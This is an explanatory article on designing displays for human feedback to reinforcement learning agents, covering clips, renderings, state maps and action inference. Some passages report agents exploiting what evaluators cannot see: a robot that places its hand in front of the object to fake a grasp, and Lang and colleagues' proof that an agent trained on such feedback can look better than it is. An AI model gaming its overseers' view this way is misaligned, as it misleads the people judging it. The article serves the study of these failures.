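# How to display states, actions and behaviour segments so that people can give feedback on reinforcement learning agents

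## What must a person see to judge an agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent acts, its environment changes in response, and a single number, the reward, scores the result. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes the agent's aim as maximising the discounted sum of future rewards, in which later rewards count for less.

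For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward as a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of scrambling an egg in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They instead show people what the agent does, ask for their judgments, and fit a reward to the answers. People usually have to judge the agent from a screen alone. Designers have used short videos, coloured grids, plots and maps of behaviour, many of them taken from tools for debugging agents. In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026) criticises research on human feedback for concentrating on training algorithms and treating the interface as an implementation detail.

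### The basic terms, in Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into blocks, and loses a life if the ball falls past the paddle. The state is the full situation at one moment: the positions of the paddle and ball, the ball's speed and direction, the blocks still standing, and the lives left. The observation is the part of the state that the agent receives as input. In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the observation was a stack of four successive frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. The agent needed more than one frame because a single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving.

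An agent's action space is the set of actions it can take. Breakout's is discrete, and we can simplify it to three actions: left, right and stay. A simulated robot's action space is continuous, and each action is a set of numbers, such as the torques at its joints. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) write the policy as a function from a state to a probability distribution over actions. In one Breakout position, for example, the policy might give left a probability of 0.7, stay 0.2 and right 0.1.

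A segment is a consecutive run of behaviour, which Christiano and colleagues define as a sequence of observation-action pairs. A segment $\sigma$ of $k$ steps has one pair $(o_t, a_t)$ for each step $t$ from 0 to $k-1$, where $o_t$ is what the agent received and $a_t$ is what it then did. Their Atari segments had 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds of play. A clip shows a segment as a video, so it contains only the pictures, not the actions.

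The agent receives observation $o_t$ and then sends action $a_t$, so the effect of $a_t$ can first appear in $o_{t+1}$. Someone who pauses the video at step 10 sees the result of action 9. The segment's last action has no frame after it, so $k$ frames can reveal at most $k-1$ actions unless the designer adds a frame.

### From behaviour to reward and back

People's answers train a reward model, a learned function that predicts how good a person would find a state, an action or a segment. In the system of Christiano and colleagues, three processes run side by side. The agent acts and trains on the model's predicted rewards. A selection routine picks pairs of segments from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person as clips. Supervised learning refits the reward model to all the answers so far. As the agent trains on the updated model, its behaviour changes, so the person sees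 different segments.

Selection is not random by default. The system keeps an ensemble of three reward models, draws about ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, and passes on those where the models disagree most. (The experimenters call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it made the results worse.)

Shi divides the middle of this loop into five steps: sampling the data, transforming it into a visual form, putting it on an interactive display, letting the person explore it, and collecting the answer. The 2017 interface does almost nothing in the second and third steps, since it plays the raw segments and waits for a key press. Shi's scheme is based on two case studies and a table of six interfaces, half of them for language models, so it can help locate design choices but doesn't measure which ones help.

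The person could press a key for the left clip, the right clip, a tie, or "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip. A "can't tell" removed the pair from the data, so the reward model learned nothing from behaviour that the display didn't make clear. In one task, the agent balanced a pendulum that often swung off the side of the screen. In their instructions, the experimenters warned contractors to expect many "can't tells" and told them to prefer an upright pendulum they could see to one they couldn't, which made staying in view part of the task.

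### The comparison formula

To fit a reward model to clicks, one needs an assumption about how people choose. Christiano and colleagues assume that the probability of preferring a segment depends on the exponential of its summed predicted reward. With $\hat r$ for the reward model,

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^2, a_t^2)}.$$

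For example, a reward model might score two Breakout segments of three steps each. In the first, the paddle reaches the ball, and the steps get 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, which sum to 1.5. In the second, the ball drops past the paddle, and the steps get 0.2, 0.1 and −0.8, which sum to −0.5. Since $e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$ and $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first segment is 4.48 / (4.48 + 0.61), or about 0.88.

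Training then penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's answer. If the person picks the first segment, the penalty is 0.13 and the model changes little. If the person picks the second, the penalty is 2.13 and the update raises the second sum and lowers the first. The real system also includes a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the 0.88 probability to 0.84.

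The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums, so adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged. The click gives information only about the totals, so the model has to infer from many overlapping comparisons that the ball was lost at the third step.

### What the screen leaves out

The formula includes the action $a_t$, but a person's answer can depend on $a_t$ only if the screen shows the action or some trace of it.

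We can treat the display as a function $D$ that maps a segment $\sigma$ to what the person sees, $D(\sigma)$. A plain clip shows the frames but not the actions. If a game's paddle is already against the left wall, "left" and "stay" lead to the same next frame, so two segments that differ only in that action have the same $D(\sigma)$, and a person has no basis for preferring either. A reward model that takes actions as input will still score both segments, but the person's answer carries no information about which score should be higher.

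Hiding the agent's actions is harmless in Breakout, because nobody cares which button it pressed when the paddle was at the wall. Christiano and colleagues left actions out of their Atari reward model, which depended on the last four observations. Hidden actions were a harder problem in the robot tasks, whose standard versions penalise large torques. The experimenters removed the penalty because torques are "not directly visible to a human supervisor". Changing the task to suit the display is a fair decision for an experiment on learning from preferences, but an engineer who worries about motor wear would need a display that shows torques.

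People guess at what they can't see. Lang and colleagues model a person who sees only some function of the states, forms a belief about the states behind it, and compares segments by their expected value under that belief. (They call what the person sees an "observation", a word that elsewhere in this literature means the agent's input.) Their model makes value and what the person sees depend only on states, but it extends easily to hidden actions. For example, a person might value a smooth walk at 2 if the motors worked gently and at 0 if they strained, but the two walks look identical. If the person thinks gentle motors are three times as likely as straining ones, they value either walk at 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.5. The straining robot therefore gets 1.5, though the person would give it 0 if they could see the motors straining.

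Lang and colleagues prove that, with a fixed display and unlimited comparisons, standard training recovers these belief-weighted values, up to an added constant, instead of the true ones, and an agent trained on them can look better than it is. The proof assumes that people's choices follow their beliefs in a simple probabilistic way. The researchers acknowledge that real people don't behave like this, and they expect the results in practice to be at least as bad.

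The Atari instructions for the 2017 contractors read, "Only decide on actions you actually witness in the clip." The wording is odd because people watching Breakout see the paddle move, but not the button presses that move it.

### What each kind of feedback requires

How much the missing actions matter depends on the kind of feedback people are asked to give. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) built *RLHF-Blender*, a configurable interface that supports ratings, comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and descriptions of important features. They had not yet run a large user study with it, so the points below about visibility are based on the logic of each task and on working designs, not on trials comparing displays.

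A person can rate a whole game of Breakout from the outcome on screen, but to rate a single choice they must also see which action the agent chose. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on the Advise algorithm, in which a trainer answers "right" or "wrong" to the agent's choice of action. The algorithm keeps a separate tally for every pair of state and action, so three "rights" and one "wrong" for going left in a given position make a score of 2. A trainer looking at a frozen frame might see only that the paddle has just slid too far right and press "wrong", even though the agent is about to go left, which is correct. The algorithm counts that answer against going left, so the trainer's misreading adds a false data point to the tally.

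A person comparing two segments needs to see less. They need both segments in the same form and enough of each to tell what happened. The display can leave out what happened before each clip. Christiano and colleagues told contractors not to care whether one agent had more lives or had reached a later level. The display needs to show actions only if the preference is partly about them, as it is with the straining motors.

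People most need to see an agent's actions when they give corrections, because they cannot propose a better action without knowing which one the agent took. In the interface of Metz and colleagues, a person scrolls through a recorded episode, picks the point where the agent went wrong and enters another action. In their example, an agent in a simple grid world makes an unnecessary turn. To correct it, the person has to find the moment, recognise that the agent turned, and know what else it could have done.

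To give action advice, a person names an action for the agent to take in a given state, so they need to see the state but not what the agent was about to do. For example, anyone who can see the ball and the paddle can advise "go left". The adviser must also know which actions are available and which is best. *CueLearner* (2025) tries to remove the need to know the best action by using "relative feedback", in which the trainer picks from a few simple choices that indicate how to improve an action. The trainer then doesn't have to work out an exact torque, but does need to see what the agent did, because "a bit more force" only makes sense relative to the force the agent used.

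An agent that operates web pages can click on anything and type anything, so an interface can't list every possible action. The annotation tool in *JEF-Hinter* (2025) lists only a handful of candidate actions that the model itself proposes. If the right one is there, the annotator selects it. If not, the annotator types a hint, such as an instruction to click a certain field first, and the model proposes a new list. This display works for an action space of any size, but the annotator depends on the model's proposals and has to write something whenever they are all wrong. *Just Do It!?* (2025) has an interface for judging completed runs of computer-using agents. It shows each step's screenshot, the agent's written reasoning and the action it took, so reviewers don't have to infer the action from two screenshots. They can also move back and forth between steps. Reviewers used the interface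 to look for agents that pursue a goal blindly, and their verdicts were not used to train a reward model.

To mark features, a person brushes over the parts of an image that matter, which in Breakout would probably be the ball and the paddle. Anything the person wants to mark must therefore appear as a separate region of the image, so they can't mark the ball's speed or a joint's torque. Demonstrations need a live view and a set of controls, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that for continuous control a person may not be able to give one at all.

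### Displays of states, actions and segments

A later paper from the same group, *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), surveys 141 papers and classifies human feedback along nine dimensions. One dimension, temporal granularity, is whether a judgment applies to a single step, a segment, an episode or the agent's behaviour as a whole. Under this dimension, the paper distinguishes displays of single states, single actions and state-action segments, and adds two broader classes for overall distributions of states and actions and for whole policies. The framework is based on reading, discussion and interviews with experts, so it is good evidence of what designers have built but weak evidence of what works.

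The game Breakout provides an example of each of the three main things to display, which are states, actions and segments. A state is a single frame of the game, which needs no further processing. For actions, DQNViz, a tool for inspecting game-playing agents, summarises each episode in a pie chart of how often the agent chose each action. The chart is divorced from the states, as Metz and colleagues put it, which limits its use for feedback. A person can learn from it that the agent went left 60% of the time, but not whether any particular move was a mistake. For segments, DQNViz plots the horizontal position in the game against time and colours each point by the action taken, so a person can see each action together with the situation in which the agent chose it.

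Metz and colleagues find that designers often leave actions implicit, so viewers must infer them by comparing one state with the next. They find the same weakness in video, the usual display for a segment. They think such inference might be reasonable when the actions are few and discrete, but infeasible when they are many or continuous. They base this on the size of the action space and cite no test with viewers.

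## When can a state be shown directly, and when must it be abstracted?

In an Atari game, the agent receives an image of the game, and a designer can show a person the same image, so the survey by Metz and colleagues uses Atari as its example of direct display. This works because Atari games were made for human players, who rely on the screen alone.

When a game's screen can be shown directly, the designer still chooses how much to show. A full-size video gives a person finer detail than the four shrunken frames that Christiano and colleagues gave their agents. A single still gives less information than those frames because it doesn't show which way the ball is moving. The designer can also add to the game's picture, as Luo and colleagues did with grids of frames tinted by action.

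### Rendering a robot from a list of numbers

Agents in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers use for robot control tasks, usually receive a list of numbers, mostly joint angles and velocities. Metz and colleagues think such a list is hard to grasp even for a few joints, so designers show a 3D rendering of the robot in its surroundings. The rendering is an abstract display because software computes it from the state and the agent never receives it.

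In HalfCheetah, a standard MuJoCo task, a flat, two-legged robot learns to run to the right. Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, a page in the Gymnasium library's documentation, lists 17 entries in the robot's observation. A viewer can read some of these entries from a still picture and others only from movement.

| Entries in the observation | Number | From one frame | From a moving picture |
|---|---|---|---|
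| Height and tilt of the body's front tip | 2 | Roughly | Roughly |
| Angles of both thighs, shins and feet | 6 | Roughly | Roughly |
| Forward speed of the front tip | 1 | No | Only against the background |
| Vertical speed and turning speed of the front tip | 2 | No | Roughly |
| Turning speeds of the six leg joints | 6 | No | Roughly, if the joint isn't too fast |

The eight positions and angles are easy to see because the robot moves in a plane, so a side-on camera loses no depth information. Viewers can still judge them only roughly. They can see that a shin is bent but can't tell 0.50 radians from 0.55.

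Showing the nine velocities takes at least two frames. By default, successive observations are 0.05 seconds apart. If the back shin turns from 0.20 to 0.45 radians between two successive frames, its average speed is 0.25 / 0.05 = 5 radians per second. The observation gives the speed at one instant, which may differ from this average because the simulator takes five smaller steps between the frames and the joint can speed up or reverse in that time.

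Forward speed can also be hard to see, because the standard camera follows the robot to keep it on screen. The robot stays in place in the image while the floor slides past. On a floor without markings, a viewer couldn't tell a fast runner from a robot that moves its legs the same way but slips on the spot.

Strictly speaking, then, a video shows each of the 17 entries at least partly. Larger robots can have entries that a video doesn't show. The Farama Foundation also documents a robot with 13 bodies, whose observation includes 17 entries for actuator forces and 78 for external forces and torques on its body parts. An ordinary rendering doesn't draw forces, so a viewer may see that a foot is on the ground, but not how hard it presses.

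A rendering can also show information that the agent doesn't receive. HalfCheetah's observation leaves out the robot's position along the track, which can encourage behaviour that doesn't depend on position. Suppose a designer draws a finish line and a person prefers the clip in which the robot is nearer to it. If the two segments have the same angles, velocities and torques, a reward model trained on observations and actions gets identical inputs for both. It therefore predicts the same total reward for each, and a probability of 0.5 whichever clip the person picks. The person's answer acts as noise in training, even though there was a good reason for it.

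### The same picture for success and failure

A still picture omits velocity, and how much this matters depends on what the person has to judge. *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL* (Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider, 2020) discusses a pendulum whose state has three entries: $\sin\theta$, $\cos\theta$ and the angular velocity $\dot\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle from the vertical. The state is (0, 1, 0) when the pendulum is balanced at the top and (0, 1, 6) when it swings through the top at 6 radians per second. The still pictures are identical, though the task has succeeded in the first case and is failing in the second. After 0.05 seconds the swinging pendulum has turned about 17 degrees, so two frames are enough to tell the cases apart.

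People can judge posture from a still image, such as whether a robot has fallen over, but they can't reliably judge balance, speed or impact. Interfaces that ask people to judge a single state therefore need to include a short clip of the moments before it, a motion trail or a printed speed.

### What one camera leaves out

Most robots move in three dimensions, but a picture has only two. In a simple camera model, a point $X$ metres to the side of the camera's axis and $Z$ metres in front of the camera appears at a horizontal position proportional to $X/Z$. A robot hand at $X = 0.1$, $Z = 1$ and a ball at $X = 0.2$, $Z = 2$ both have $X/Z = 0.1$, so the hand covers the ball in the image even though they are about a metre apart.

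OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work by Christiano and colleagues, describes an agent that exploited this gap. People judged clips of a simulated robot meant to grasp an object. The agent learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

This can happen even if the agent has no notion of deception. Some early clips will show the hand in front of the object by chance. If people mistake these for grasps and prefer them, the reward model scores that arrangement highly, and training makes it more common. The proof by Lang and colleagues about fixed displays implies that more comparisons from the same camera wouldn't correct the error.

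The experimenters added thick white lines to the scene to help people estimate depth. Lines at fixed places can act as a ruler. If the hand covers a line that lies in front of the object, the viewer knows the hand is too near the camera. OpenAI reports that the lines addressed this problem but gives no figures for how well people judged grasps with and without them.

An alternative is to add a second camera. A side view would show that the hand and ball in the example are a metre apart. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* describes a robot-hand system that uses three cameras to resolve ambiguity and occlusion, though the images are processed by a neural network that estimates the object's position and orientation, not watched by a person. Extra views demand more attention from people, who would have to watch four videos to compare two clips from two angles.

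A moving camera could avoid some of the occlusion that occurs with a fixed one. *EgoAVFlow* (2026), which studied robots that adjust their own viewpoint, found that no fixed viewpoint kept full visibility throughout a task. *VISTA* (2026) plans camera paths for videos of household appliances in use. People who watched five such tasks rated the planned paths above a fixed camera on every question, including how well the camera avoided occlusion. They rated only the camera work, so the result doesn't show that viewers would judge an agent more accurately. When people compare two clips to give feedback, both clips would need the same camera path, or people might compare the camera work instead of the agent's behaviour.

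### Does the viewpoint matter for feedback?

The most direct evidence comes from *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025), in which 31 people compared pairs of robot paths past a standing person and some boxes. Each participant judged the same 25 pairs three times: in virtual reality, in a video from above, and in a video from the standing person's position. The robot's goal was part of its state, but none of the views marked it, so viewers couldn't know in advance where the robot was heading.

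A participant's answers about the same pair in two different views agreed 67 to 69% of the time on average. The disagreements could come from the change of view or from random error, and the agreement rate alone can't separate the two because nobody judged the same pair twice in the same view. For example, if a person has a fixed preference for each pair but clicks the wrong button 19% of the time, two rounds of answers would agree with probability $0.81^2 + 0.19^2 \approx 0.69$, even if viewpoint had no effect.

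The pattern of disagreements suggests that the view had a real effect. When people changed their minds between views, they tended to choose shorter, straighter paths in the overhead videos and paths that left more room around the person in virtual reality. De Heuvel and colleagues didn't test this pattern for significance because they hadn't controlled how the two paths in a pair differed. They also trained a policy on the answers from each view. The closest distance to the person averaged 1.33 metres for the virtual-reality policy and 1.20 metres for the overhead policy. Without figures for repeated training runs, it's hard to say how much of that gap is due to chance.

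Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Point of View*, found a similar effect in ratings. They showed 24 people identical robot paths through a group of pedestrians. People rated the robot as more disturbing from the viewpoint of the nearest pedestrian, whom it passed at 0.95 metres, than from overhead. Ratings of how sociable it seemed did not differ significantly between those two views. The ratings weren't used to train an agent, but they suggest that an overhead view can hide discomfort even though it shows every position accurately. An overhead view is suitable for questions about the route, but people judging comfort need to see the robot from the viewpoint of the person it passes.

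### Feature values beside the picture

When a picture leaves out a number that matters, a designer can print or plot the number. Vizarel, a debugging tool by Deshpande and colleagues, plots each entry of the state against time beside a rendering. When the user points at a moment in the plot, the matching picture appears. For the pendulum, the curve for $\dot\theta$ shows at once whether it is balanced or swinging through the top. For a robot with many joints, the separate curves may not be intuitive, so the tool keeps the rendering too.

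HalfCheetah would need 17 curves, which is too many to read while judging a clip, so the designer has to choose which to show. Vizarel can help with this by highlighting the entries whose standard deviation across a user-selected group of states exceeds a threshold. If the robot's tilt barely varies across the group but the speed of its front foot varies widely, only the foot's speed is highlighted. Angles and speeds come in different units, so a single threshold will mostly highlight whichever has the larger numbers unless someone rescales them first.

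The choice of which state entries to display can also steer people's judgment. HalfCheetah's built-in reward is its forward speed minus a small penalty for large torques. If the interface prints forward speed under each clip, people may pick the clip with the higher number, and the reward model will learn most of a formula that the designer already had. People's feedback is more useful for qualities that no entry measures, such as whether the gait looks natural. Readouts are best kept for facts that people need but can't see. Deshpande and colleagues demonstrate Vizarel by debugging a HalfCheetah agent, which shows what such a display can offer an expert but not how it affects feedback.

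### From similar states to a graph

Feature values still describe one state at a time. To summarise a long episode, a tool can group similar states and show one example from each group. *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to Atari games for viewers with no training in reinforcement learning.

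They begin by compressing each frame $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, called its code. A pair of neural networks learns to do this: an encoder turns the frame into a code, and a decoder rebuilds the frame from the code. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is large when the decoder rebuilds the frame badly. The second penalises codes that stray from a simple reference distribution $p(z)$. Setting $\beta$ above 1 strengthens the penalty, which encourages the encoder to put separate facts, such as how many blocks are left, into separate numbers. This doesn't always work, and some of the numbers have no clear meaning.

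The clustering algorithm ST-DBSCAN then groups the codes. It forms a cluster where enough codes are both similar and close in time. If similar Breakout frames occur at steps 10 to 30 and again at steps 200 to 220, they can form two clusters, which preserves the order of events.

For each cluster, the tool decodes the median code into a picture of a typical state. These pictures are the nodes of a graph, connected by lines in the order the agent passed through them. The interface shows the graph as a map, with similar states close together and moving dots to mark the flow of time. A slider below the map shows the same pictures from left to right.

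A decoder reconstructs the picture on each node from a median code, which may match no state that ever occurred. The decoder can also leave out Breakout's ball, which covers so few pixels that most of the image would still be correct. Someone judging whether the paddle is in the right place would then not see the most important object. A feedback tool could avoid both problems by showing the recorded frame whose code is nearest the median.

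Takagi and colleagues tested the interface with nine people, all with a background in computer science. For each of five games, participants watched an animation of play and had to pick the matching recording from six, each from a different agent. They did this once with the recordings shown as ordinary animations and once with the graph and slider. Accuracy, confidence and perceived difficulty did not differ significantly between the two displays in any game.

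The test was too small to support the researchers' claim that the accuracies are comparable. Each display got only nine answers per game. Even seven correct answers with one display and three with the other would not have been a significant difference (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.15). Finding a match is also a different task from deciding which behaviour is better.

Participants used the slider more than the map, and several commented that they liked being able to inspect snapshots without waiting for an animation to loop. Participants disagreed about the map, and some found it cluttered. One said that with so many frames missing, "you have to make a mental leap" to connect the clusters to the game.

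### What distance on a map means

A projection method turns every state into a dot on a flat map. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this by finding the directions in which the data vary most and projecting the states onto two of them. Because this projection can shrink the distance between two states but can't increase it, dots far apart on a PCA map stand for states that differ, while neighbouring dots may stand for states that differ in a direction the map has dropped.

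A common alternative, t-SNE, concentrates on neighbours. It gives each pair of states $i$ and $j$ a weight based on their original distance $d_{ij}$, and each pair of dots a weight based on their distance $D_{ij}$ on the map:

$$p_{j|i} \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right), \qquad q_{ij} \propto \frac{1}{1 + D_{ij}^2}.$$

It then moves the dots until the two sets of weights match as closely as possible. With $\sigma_i = 1$, two states at distance 1 get a weight of 0.61 before scaling, two at distance 10 get about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, and two at distance 20 get about $10^{-87}$. The last two weights are both practically zero, so placing the pair at distance 20 twice as far apart as the pair at distance 10 barely improves the match.

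Dots that sit close together on a t-SNE map usually stand for similar states, but the distance between two clusters is a poor guide to how different they are. The area of a cluster is unreliable too, because the method adjusts its distance scale $\sigma_i$ to how crowded each neighbourhood is. The axes have no units, and another run from a different random start can produce a different layout. UMAP, a newer method, also builds its map from near neighbours and should be read with similar caution.

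Which states appear close together on a map also depends on the data used to make it. Suppose the data are Breakout pixels, and each changed pixel adds 1 to the squared distance. Moving a four-pixel ball from just above the paddle to just below it changes eight pixels, which gives a distance of about 2.8. Breaking eight blocks of 20 pixels each changes 160 pixels, which gives a distance of about 12.6. The map would put the saved ball and the lost ball side by side and place two equally good positions far apart. Some tools instead project the numbers inside the agent's network, as Zahavy and colleagues did with t-SNE. Neighbouring dots then stand for states that the network represents similarly, which is useful for finding the cause of a mistake, but a person might still judge those states differently.

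### VISITOR

*VISITOR* (Metz, Bykovets and colleagues, 2023) presents an analysis tool built around such a map. The tool puts the states of all the agents under study on one shared UMAP projection, so a user can see where two agents behave differently. The developers preferred UMAP to PCA and t-SNE because they found it balanced local and overall structure better, but they report no user test of the three methods.

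When zoomed out, the map shows only the density of states. As the user zooms in, lines appear between successive states, then dots, then small pictures of the states. The tool proposes clusters, again using ST-DBSCAN, and the user can name them. A linked chart plots the reward over time, and selecting a moment on it shows the rendering of that state. Another layer merges nearly identical states and highlights "decision points", where the paths of different policies split or join.

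Eight experts tried the tool on three Atari games. Six of these experts used an early version, where they underused the map and found it hard to interpret and sometimes overwhelming. Even after a detailed explanation, most only partly understood how positions on the map related to the game. They relied on the reward chart and pictures of single states. The team then added the decision-point layer, and the four experts in the second round gave it an average rating of 5.5 out of 7.

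The map did help some of the experts. In Seaquest, a submarine game with a limited supply of oxygen, two experts first noticed from the map that the agent had learned to surface for air. They saw that height on the map roughly matched the submarine's position in the game, though the axis only happened to have this meaning here. All eight experts found the main events in Breakout, but only two of the five who analysed Seaquest realised that the agent had to collect divers before it could refill its oxygen. The study had no group without the map, so it can't show how much the map contributed to these results.

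VISITOR's state map works with any number of actions because its dots represent states. Renderings have the same advantage, so HalfCheetah's six continuous torques don't make the robot any harder to draw. But all three games in the VISITOR study had discrete actions, so the study doesn't show how well experts read such maps for a robot. The team also mapped the movements of medical instruments in simulated operations, but only as an example.

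### Fidelity against ease of understanding

The feedback survey by Metz and colleagues describes a trade-off between fidelity, or how accurately the agent's behaviour is described, and ease of understanding. Designers have to filter or abstract information to make it understandable, which limits fidelity. For example, the 17 numbers that describe HalfCheetah's state are exact but almost unreadable, whereas anyone can follow the approximate rendering.

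Omitting more detail doesn't always make a display easier to read, though. A projected map omits far more than a rendering, yet the VISITOR experts found it harder to read. People are used to watching bodies and objects move, but most have little practice reading UMAP projections. Heavier abstraction is mainly useful for showing many states at once. Fifty HalfCheetah episodes of 1,000 steps take about 42 minutes to watch at normal speed, but their states fit on one map. People can therefore use a map to find behaviour worth judging, but it is a poor basis for the judgement itself.

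The risk grows when a person's answer applies to a whole group of states. In VISITOR, a label on a cluster spreads to every state inside it, which is convenient for taking notes. Suppose a feedback tool did the same with a cluster of 200 Breakout frames, in which the paddle is well placed in 150 and just too late in 50. One click on "good" would create 50 false labels, all on near misses, where the reward model's accuracy matters most. Tools that ask people to rank clusters face the same problem. A designer can limit the damage by letting the person check a sample of the cluster's recorded frames before the label spreads.

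## Can people infer an agent's actions by watching the states change?

People may be able to infer an agent's actions from a rendering or a map of states, even though neither shows the actions directly, because each action changes the state. The number of actions is a poor predictor of whether viewers can do this, although Metz and colleagues expect them to manage it only when there are few actions.

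### When a change reveals the action

Suppose the agent is in state $s$ and the environment has no randomness, so action $a$ always leads to the same next state, $f(s,a)$. A viewer sees one picture before the action and one after. They can name the action only if every other available action would have led to a different second picture:

$$D(f(s,a')) \neq D(f(s,a)) \quad \text{for every } a' \neq a.$$

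Here "different" must mean different enough for a person to notice. The condition can hold in one state and fail in another. In Breakout, for example, it holds when the paddle is in the middle of the screen but not when the paddle is against the left wall.

Viewers also need to know which actions exist and what each one does. Christiano and colleagues told their Atari contractors to play each game for five minutes before judging any clips, because it's often hard to tell what a game is about from short clips.

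When several actions could explain a change, a viewer can only weigh them up. Bayes' rule gives the ideal way to do it:

$$P(a \mid s,s') = \frac{P(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_b P(s' \mid s,b)\,\pi(b \mid s)}.$$

The first factor in the numerator is how likely action $a$ was to produce the new state $s'$. The second is how often the viewer expects the agent to choose $a$ in state $s$. At the left wall, "left" and "stay" lead to the same picture, so the first factor is equal for both and the viewer must rely on their expectations. Someone who expects the agent to stay nine times out of ten will always guess "stay". They will be wrong whenever the agent does something unusual, which is often the behaviour that most needs feedback.

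### Breakout's buttons

Farama Foundation's *Breakout*, a documentation page for the Atari environments, lists a fourth action besides the three used so far, "fire", which serves the ball at the start and after each lost life. Before the serve, a viewer can tell all four apart if the paddle has room to move, because two of them move the paddle, "fire" launches the ball, and doing nothing leaves the screen unchanged. Once the ball is in play, "fire" has no effect and looks the same as doing nothing.

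The game can also accept all 18 actions of the Atari console, which combine nine joystick positions with the fire button pressed or not. The paddle moves only sideways, so up-right should look the same as right. While the ball is in play, the 18 actions then have only three visible results, each produced by six actions. Farama Foundation's *Environments* explains that most games by default offer a smaller set, which leaves out the actions that have no effect.

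Randomness causes a different problem because the game may execute an action the agent didn't choose. Some versions of Breakout have a 25% chance of repeating the last executed action instead of the agent's new choice. Suppose a version without frame skipping has this setting, and the agent's choice differs from the last executed action on 40% of steps. The game then executes an action the agent didn't choose on 0.25 × 0.4 = 10% of steps. A viewer may correctly see that the paddle went left but wrongly blame the agent for choosing that action. Even with sharper pictures, the viewer would need a record of the agent's choices to tell whether it chose to go left.

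The current version also repeats each action for four frames. This is not a problem if the display has one picture per action, as the Atari clips of Christiano and colleagues did. If a display shows only every second step, the viewer sees the combined effect of two actions. If each press moves the paddle the same distance, left then right, right then left, and staying twice all leave it where it started. Of the nine possible pairs, only left-left and right-right produce a unique result.

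### HalfCheetah's torques

A HalfCheetah action is a set of six torques, each between −1 and 1, for the two thighs, shins and feet. Even if each torque could take only five values (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1), there would be $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations.

Different torques generally lead to different next states. A program with the exact angles and speeds, and a good model of the robot's mechanics, could often calculate which torques produced a change. A person watching the rendering can't, because the differences are too small to see and the joints affect one another. When a shin swings forward, for example, the cause may be the torque at the knee, the torque at the hip or the push of the ground.

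Some torques barely move the robot at all. Take a single joint at rest, ignore gravity, friction and the rest of the body, and suppose that a torque of 1 accelerates it at 10 radians per second squared. If the torque stays at 1 for two seconds, the joint turns ½ × 10 × 2² = 20 radians, or more than three full turns. (A real leg would hit its limit long before that.)

If the torque instead alternates between +1 and −1 at every step of 0.05 seconds, the first step brings the joint up to 0.5 radians per second and the second brings it back to rest. Its average speed is 0.25 radians per second, so it turns 0.5 radians in two seconds, one-fortieth as far as before. It moves about 0.7 degrees between frames.

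The effort is the same in both cases. According to the Farama Foundation, HalfCheetah's standard reward subtracts a control cost at each step:

$$c_t = 0.1 \sum_{i=1}^{6} a_{t,i}^2.$$

Squaring removes the sign, so alternating torques receive the same penalty as steady ones of equal size. With all six torques at +1 or −1, the penalty is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 per step. At 0.05 seconds per step, a two-second clip has 40 steps and a total penalty of 24, compared with zero for a robot that applies no torque.

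A control cost of 24 is a large penalty, because it cancels 1.2 metres of progress. The forward part of the reward is the robot's speed in metres per second, summed over the steps, which comes to 20 for every metre covered. If one robot gets a metre further than another but has a control cost 24 higher, it gets a lower standard reward, though a person watching the two clips would probably rank it higher.

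How much a real joint shakes depends on the weight of the limb and the strength of the motor. A strong motor on a light limb would produce a visible tremble, and a viewer might well suspect wasted effort but would find it hard to judge how much. In the simple joint above, halving the torques halves the movement but cuts the torque penalty from 24 to 6. A video that showed only every second step would show the joint at the same point in each cycle, so the tremble would disappear.

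### What programs recover from video

An inverse dynamics model predicts an action from what happened before and after it. Researchers train these models on recordings that include the actions, then use them to label videos that don't. Their results give some idea of how much a video reveals about the actions.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained a model to infer players' actions from video, using 1,962 hours of people playing Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building. Twenty times per second, a player can press any combination of 20 keys and buttons and move the mouse. The researchers sorted mouse movements into 11 sizes along each axis, so each step has $2^{20} \times 11^2$, or about 127 million, possible combinations (including pointless ones such as forward and back together).

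On recordings it hadn't trained on, the model got 90.6% of keypresses right. For mouse movements it reached an $R^2$ of 0.97, meaning its squared errors added up to 3% of the movements' total variation. Mouse movements are easy to see because they turn the player's whole view or move a cursor. But $R^2$ gives most weight to large movements, so a model can score well while misjudging small ones.

The model also used what happened after each action. It processed 128 frames (6.4 seconds) at a time, and the researchers kept only its predictions for the middle 64. Every action they labelled was therefore followed by at least 1.6 seconds of play, except at the very end of a video. A person judging from a paused frame has much less information.

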